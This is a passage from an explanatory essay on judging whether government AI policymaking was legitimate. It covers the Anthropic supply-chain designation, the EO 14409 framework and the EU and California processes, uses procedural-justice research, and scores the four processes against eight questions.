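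3. Did officials hear those burdened? Find out what the party knew when it spoke. Anthropic and the department had exchanged emails and draft contracts since December, and Hegseth had given the company a three-day ultimatum. The judge still found that it had no hearing, because it had never seen the security case against it.
4. Was the range of outside parties balanced? The best evidence is a log of meetings and calls, including those before the first draft. A count of written comments misses the stage at which companies seem to have most of their advantage.
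5. Did officials give reasons? Compare the reasons they gave at the time with later ones. In March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned the court that Anthropic might shut off its model during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. He also cited a leaked memo by Dario Amodei, although the article that revealed it is dated the day after the designation.
6. Did any input change the result? Compare the drafts and look for something that officials wanted and gave up, such as the 90-day review period in the May draft of Executive Order 14409. It's worth checking whether anyone besides the industry won a change.
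7. Was secrecy or haste no greater than needed? Ask what harm one more day, or one more published page, would have done. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), saw possible reasons to classify the framework's benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Later events can help too. The Defense Department eventually filed its entire record on the court's public docket, so secrecy hardly explains why it hadn't shown Anthropic the case.
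8. Can people challenge and correct mistakes? Look for a deadline, a reviewer other than the original decision-maker, and a case in which somebody won. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, but Anthropic had to persuade the department that had imposed them.

For the seventh question, American courts use a rough formula from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the private party's interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the burden the extra procedure would put on the government. A phone call to check one technical fact is easy to justify under this formula because it takes little effort and can prevent a large mistake.

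Officials often defend a missed step by saying it made no difference. In the Anthropic case, the government argued that Hegseth was committed to his decision anyway. The judge answered that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result, and that Hegseth might have changed his mind with better information. The judge's test seems sensible for other reviewers too, since the people who skipped a step are in a poor position to judge what it would have achieved.

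### Who does the judging

Courts can demand documents, read secret evidence in private and cancel a decision. In the Anthropic case, the judge said the record had "gotten worse for the government" by July, after the release of emails between Amodei and Michael (FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). But courts act only when someone with the right to sue does so, and they judge only whether the decision was lawful. They can also be slow. The Anthropic ruling came six months after Hegseth's announcement, though an earlier order had already suspended the measures.

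Courts can also disagree about the same events. The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. A month later, the D.C. Circuit found that a contract dispute, not Anthropic's advocacy, had caused the designation. According to National Law Review, it also accepted the department's wish for a "clean break" instead of a review of each system that used the company's models. The two statutes define supply chain risk differently, which explains part of the split but not the disagreement about motive. A reviewer should therefore treat a judgment as strong but not conclusive evidence about the process.

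Inspectors general can read an agency's files, including classified ones, and interview its staff, but they can only recommend changes. The heads of several departments, including Defense and the Treasury, can stop an investigation on national security grounds if they tell Congress. The White House has no inspector general. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which answered the request for the EO 14409 framework's records, is part of the White House, so no inspector general covers it. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine the June letter.

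The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and usually investigates when a committee asks. It is good at finding patterns across many decisions, and has done so for rules issued without prior public comment. It has a legal right to agency records, but has had trouble enforcing it against the White House. When the GAO asked whom Vice President Dick Cheney's 2001 energy policy task force had met, Cheney refused to say. The GAO sued, but in 2002 Judge John Bates dismissed the case, ruling that the GAO's head had no standing to bring it.

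Legislatures have the widest formal powers. They can compel testimony, see secret documents and change the law. In Congress, though, the majority party generally controls subpoenas, so the Democratic senators who wrote to the administration with questions about the framework in August and October couldn't force anyone to answer.

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions. In November 2025 the ombudsman found maladministration in how the European Commission had rushed several legislative proposals, partly because the Commission hadn't properly justified the urgency. The finding isn't binding, but no American body has quite the same job of judging whether officials had to hurry.

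Journalists and scholars have no special powers, and usually rely on leaks, interviews and records requests. They can be very effective if they wait long enough. In 2007 the Washington Post obtained the list that the GAO had failed to get, which named about 300 groups and individuals who had met Cheney's task force. Most of the environmental groups shared a single meeting, held after the task force had met with other parties at least 40 times and largely finished a draft.

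People are trying to get the framework's records sooner than that. The Daily Signal reported that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation made his own request and argued that agencies such as the Treasury can't claim executive privilege. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists six declarations supporting the group's request for a quick court order, including ones from California state senator Josh Becker and Tech Policy Press editor Justin Hendrix. Reviewers like these depend on documents that they can't force the government to release.

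They also depend on officials keeping the documents. In April 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Presidential Records Act, which makes the president's papers public property, is unconstitutional. Judge Bates, who had ruled for Cheney in 2002, disagreed. He found a substantial risk that the government was no longer fully complying with the act, especially for records on personal devices and records the president discards (Law&Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*). His order covered the White House staff but not the president or vice president. Phone calls like those before the cancelled signing in May 2026 leave little record unless someone on the staff writes a note.

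### Why people accept decisions

None of these reviewers measures whether the public accepts a decision. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this, and their results support consultation less strongly than its advocates often assume.

Most of this research builds on the work of the psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the police or courts had treated them fairly tended to think better of those authorities, even when the result went against them. Those who saw the authorities as legitimate also reported breaking fewer laws. In Tyler's view, people look for a chance to speak, neutrality, respect and signs that the official means well.

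His Chicago study shows a correlation, which may arise because people who already trust the police describe any encounter as fair. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the evidence in 2017 and thought researchers had not yet shown that fair treatment causes people to obey the law. Field trials have had conflicting results. In Queensland, police followed a script designed to sound fair at 30 of 60 roadside breath-testing operations, and drivers who heard it rated the police more highly. When researchers repeated the trial in Scotland, drivers' satisfaction fell.

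The evidence that participation increases acceptance is stronger in small communities. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (2010), the economist Benjamin Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either at meetings of local representatives or by a direct vote. Villagers were much more satisfied after a vote and more willing to contribute to the project. The two methods led to fairly similar projects, so people seem to have valued the vote itself, although choosing a road or a well for a village is very different from making a national rule on AI.

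Most people care more about getting the result they want than about whether the procedure was fair. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues tested this in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), with survey and field experiments that varied both the procedure and the result. Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but liking the outcome had by far the strongest effect. Feinstein and Walters's experiments on American agencies were more favorable to participation, perhaps partly because their respondents were evaluating agencies and had no personal stake in a decision.

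Transparency has mixed effects on whether people accept a decision. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues gave people different descriptions of how a school had reached a decision. Officials who met in private and then carefully explained themselves gained about as much acceptance as officials who met openly. Openness did better only when the discussion was close to ideal. In another experiment that year, with 1,032 participants, de Fine Licht found that transparency was less helpful when the decision involved trade-offs over life, death or well-being than when it concerned culture and leisure. A government's decision about how much risk of a cyberattack to accept is probably closer to the first kind.

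Experiments on AI policy are scarce. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), in which Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people about EU decisions made by politicians, by an AI system or by both together. Respondents rated politicians alone highest for giving citizens a say. They saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians working with AI in the quality of the process and its results, but they tended to think it illegitimate for AI to decide alone. Because the study is about using AI in government, it gives only indirect evidence about who should make AI policy.

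Nearly two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will make sure people use AI appropriately, according to polling that CBS News reported in September 2026. In the same report, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the government's review of his company's Astra model "productive". His satisfaction is useful evidence that the scheme can work for a large developer, but much weaker evidence that it is fair, since OpenAI had helped edit the draft. It may be harder to get other firms to accept the scheme, because companies that officials hadn't briefed might not know enough to volunteer (Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*).

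### How a sham can win acceptance

In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave 179 students a goal for how much work to do on a task. Some students could give their opinion before the researchers set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it fairer than those who couldn't speak at all.

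An official could privately tell his staff what he has decided, then invite public comments, thank everyone warmly and gain some acceptance without considering a single argument. In a 2005 review of the research, Robert MacCoun called procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" because people who value a fair hearing are easier to satisfy with one that only looks fair.

Giving people a chance to speak does not always make them more satisfied with the result. Robert Folger and colleagues found in the 1970s that it could make people angrier about a bad result if they learned that others also thought it unfair. Organised groups are also harder to fool than students in an experiment, because they compare drafts and talk to each other. Still, an official who measures success by a satisfaction survey has a reason to make participants feel appreciated instead of improving the policy. A reviewer should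 therefore report acceptance separately from the score.

### Four processes compared

The table scores the June 2026 letter, the EO 14409 framework, the EU code of practice and the California working group. A 2 means mostly yes, a 1 means partly or that the evidence is disputed, and a 0 means no or hardly at all. If officials could have settled a point by publishing something and didn't, that point scores at most 1. The scores are illustrative, and a reasonable person could disagree with several of them.

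| Question | June letter | EO 14409 framework | EU code | California group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | 1: Congress allowed interim controls, but remote use may not be an export | 1: A president can ask for cooperation, but officials have published no basis for more | 2: The AI Act provides for a code | 2: A governor can ask for advice |
| Agencies | 1: Several departments took part, apparently without CAISI | 1: The order gave several agencies roles, but didn't name CAISI | 2: National regulators had a role in reviewing it | 1: Agencies could comment, but had no separate step that is on record |
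| Those burdened | 1: Amodei argued his case without seeing the evidence | 1: Three labs edited a draft, but most smaller developers apparently didn't | 2: Developers could respond to three drafts | 2: Developers could respond to the draft |
| Balance | 0: The only outsiders known to have spoken to officials were from companies | 0: The only outsiders known to have seen a draft were from companies | 1: Nearly 1,000 people took part, but developers had extra workshops | 1: Submissions were balanced, but hardly any came from residents |
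| Reasons | 0: Lutnick gave no supporting facts | 0: Officials won't release the text | 1: The chairs explained their drafts better than their late changes | 2: The group explained its advice and its use of comments |
| Influence | 1: The calls didn't stop the order, but later talks helped to end it | 1: Nobody outside knows which edits officials accepted | 1: The text changed a lot, but it's often unclear why | 2: The group showed how comments affected its report |
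| Secrecy or haste | 1: The danger may have justified acting that day, but not weeks without a proper explanation | 0: Officials withheld every page | 1: Drafts were public, but the last changes skipped comment | 2: The group published a draft and relied on no secret evidence |
| Correction | 1: Commerce lifted the controls, but no independent body could hear an appeal | 0: Officials have published no way to contest a finding | 2: Companies can comply in other ways, and the EU can revise the code | 2: Legislators could reject or amend the advice |
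| Total out of 16 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 14 |

Perhaps the most surprising result is that a letter written in a day scores higher than a framework that took two months, partly because of what happened after the letter. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company's technical staff met officials almost daily at first, and the controls ended in less than three weeks. The framework was still secret in December.

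But two points is a small gap. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing or agreed threshold. A scorer who agreed might give the letter 0 for both the hearing and influence, which would bring it level with the framework at 4. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains that developers may ask the government early on whether a model they are still building meets the secret threshold. A defender of the framework could argue that this justifies a 1 for correction, since it gives a developer some chance to discuss the finding before it matters.

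A process earns no points for speed under the eight questions, so a scorer who values speed has to add a ninth. It could give the letter 2 points for taking a day, the framework 1 for two months, and the other processes 0 for about nine months. A scorer who values participation instead can leave out the speed question and triple the weight of the three questions about balance, influence and the people burdened.

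| Weighting | June letter | EO 14409 framework | EU code | California group | Order from the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | 4 | 12 | 14 | California, EU, letter, framework |
| Speed counts as one question | 8 | 5 | 12 | 14 | No change |
| Speed counts as five questions | 16 | 9 | 12 | 14 | Letter, California, EU, framework |
| Participation counts triple | 10 | 8 | 20 | 24 | No change |

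The letter ranks above the EU code only if speed counts for more than three of the other questions combined, and above California only if speed counts for more than four. That much weight may be fair in a real emergency, when a nine-month process would be useless. It would be odd to weight speed so heavily for the framework, which the government had planned in advance. The framework stays last under all four weightings, though a harsher scorer who also favoured participation would put the letter below it, giving the letter 4 and the framework 8.

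Comparing an emergency order with a nine-month study is a little unfair, so it also helps to compare the letter with what officials could have done the same day. They could have asked CAISI for its opinion, sent Anthropic a written summary of the unclassified evidence and added a page of facts to the letter. Those steps would have raised its score from 6 to 10 without keeping Fable 5 online any longer than necessary. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and described the licence procedure in the letter, so adding a paragraph of reasons would not have been much extra work.

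Two people with different sympathies should score a process separately before discussing it. For the June letter, one might be a critic like Transformer's writer and the other someone who agrees with the official in Lawrence's report who blamed Anthropic's recklessness. Where their scores differ by two points, they have probably found a factual question worth investigating.

### Signs of consultation for show

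The clearest sign of a sham consultation is that the decision was made before it began. Cheney's task force, for example, had nearly reached its decision when it met the environmental groups. A reviewer can often detect an early decision from the dates of drafts, press releases and meeting invitations alone.

It's also suspicious when officials plan the publicity for a policy more carefully than its disclosure. According to Semafor, officials told companies at the August meeting that the framework would stay private, and also promised a public event later that month to promote it. An audience that couldn't read the framework couldn't usefully criticise it.

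Other signs of an illegitimate process take more work to find. Officials may cite the number of participants but never an argument that changed their minds. Every change may match what they already wanted. They may invite a well-known critic, stop returning her calls after she objects, and still list her as a participant. Or the stated reasons may change whenever someone disproves one, as they did in the Anthropic case.

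A single sign proves little. A three-day deadline may reflect a real emergency, and a draft may stay the same because the comments were weak. Officials can dispel suspicion fairly easily if they kept a record of the main objections and their replies. If they say they have no such record, it's reasonable to suspect them more.

### What a checklist misses

Any checklist tends to give open processes lower scores because their faults are easier to see. People know about the EU code's private workshops and late deletions because the drafters published so much else. The framework may have worse faults that outsiders haven't seen. Capping the score when evidence is withheld partly corrects this, but only if the reviewer notices that something is missing.

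Adding up scores can also mislead because a strength in one area often doesn't make up for a failure in another. An order with no legal authority is unlawful however widely officials consulted, so a 0 for authority should probably fail the whole process regardless of the total. None of the four processes scored 0 for authority. A similar rule might apply to the hearing when an order targets one company.

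Agencies that know the questions will learn to satisfy them with little effort. They can hold a meeting with each group, write a page of reasons and name an appeals officer who never grants an appeal. Reviewers can make this harder by checking a few cases in detail. For example, they can check whether a hospital's comment about repair times reached the person who set the deadline.

The California group's high score can also be misleading. The group had no power to bind anyone, which made it much easier to be open and to avoid offending anyone with a right to sue. A reviewer who scored only the experts would miss the later stage, when legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53.
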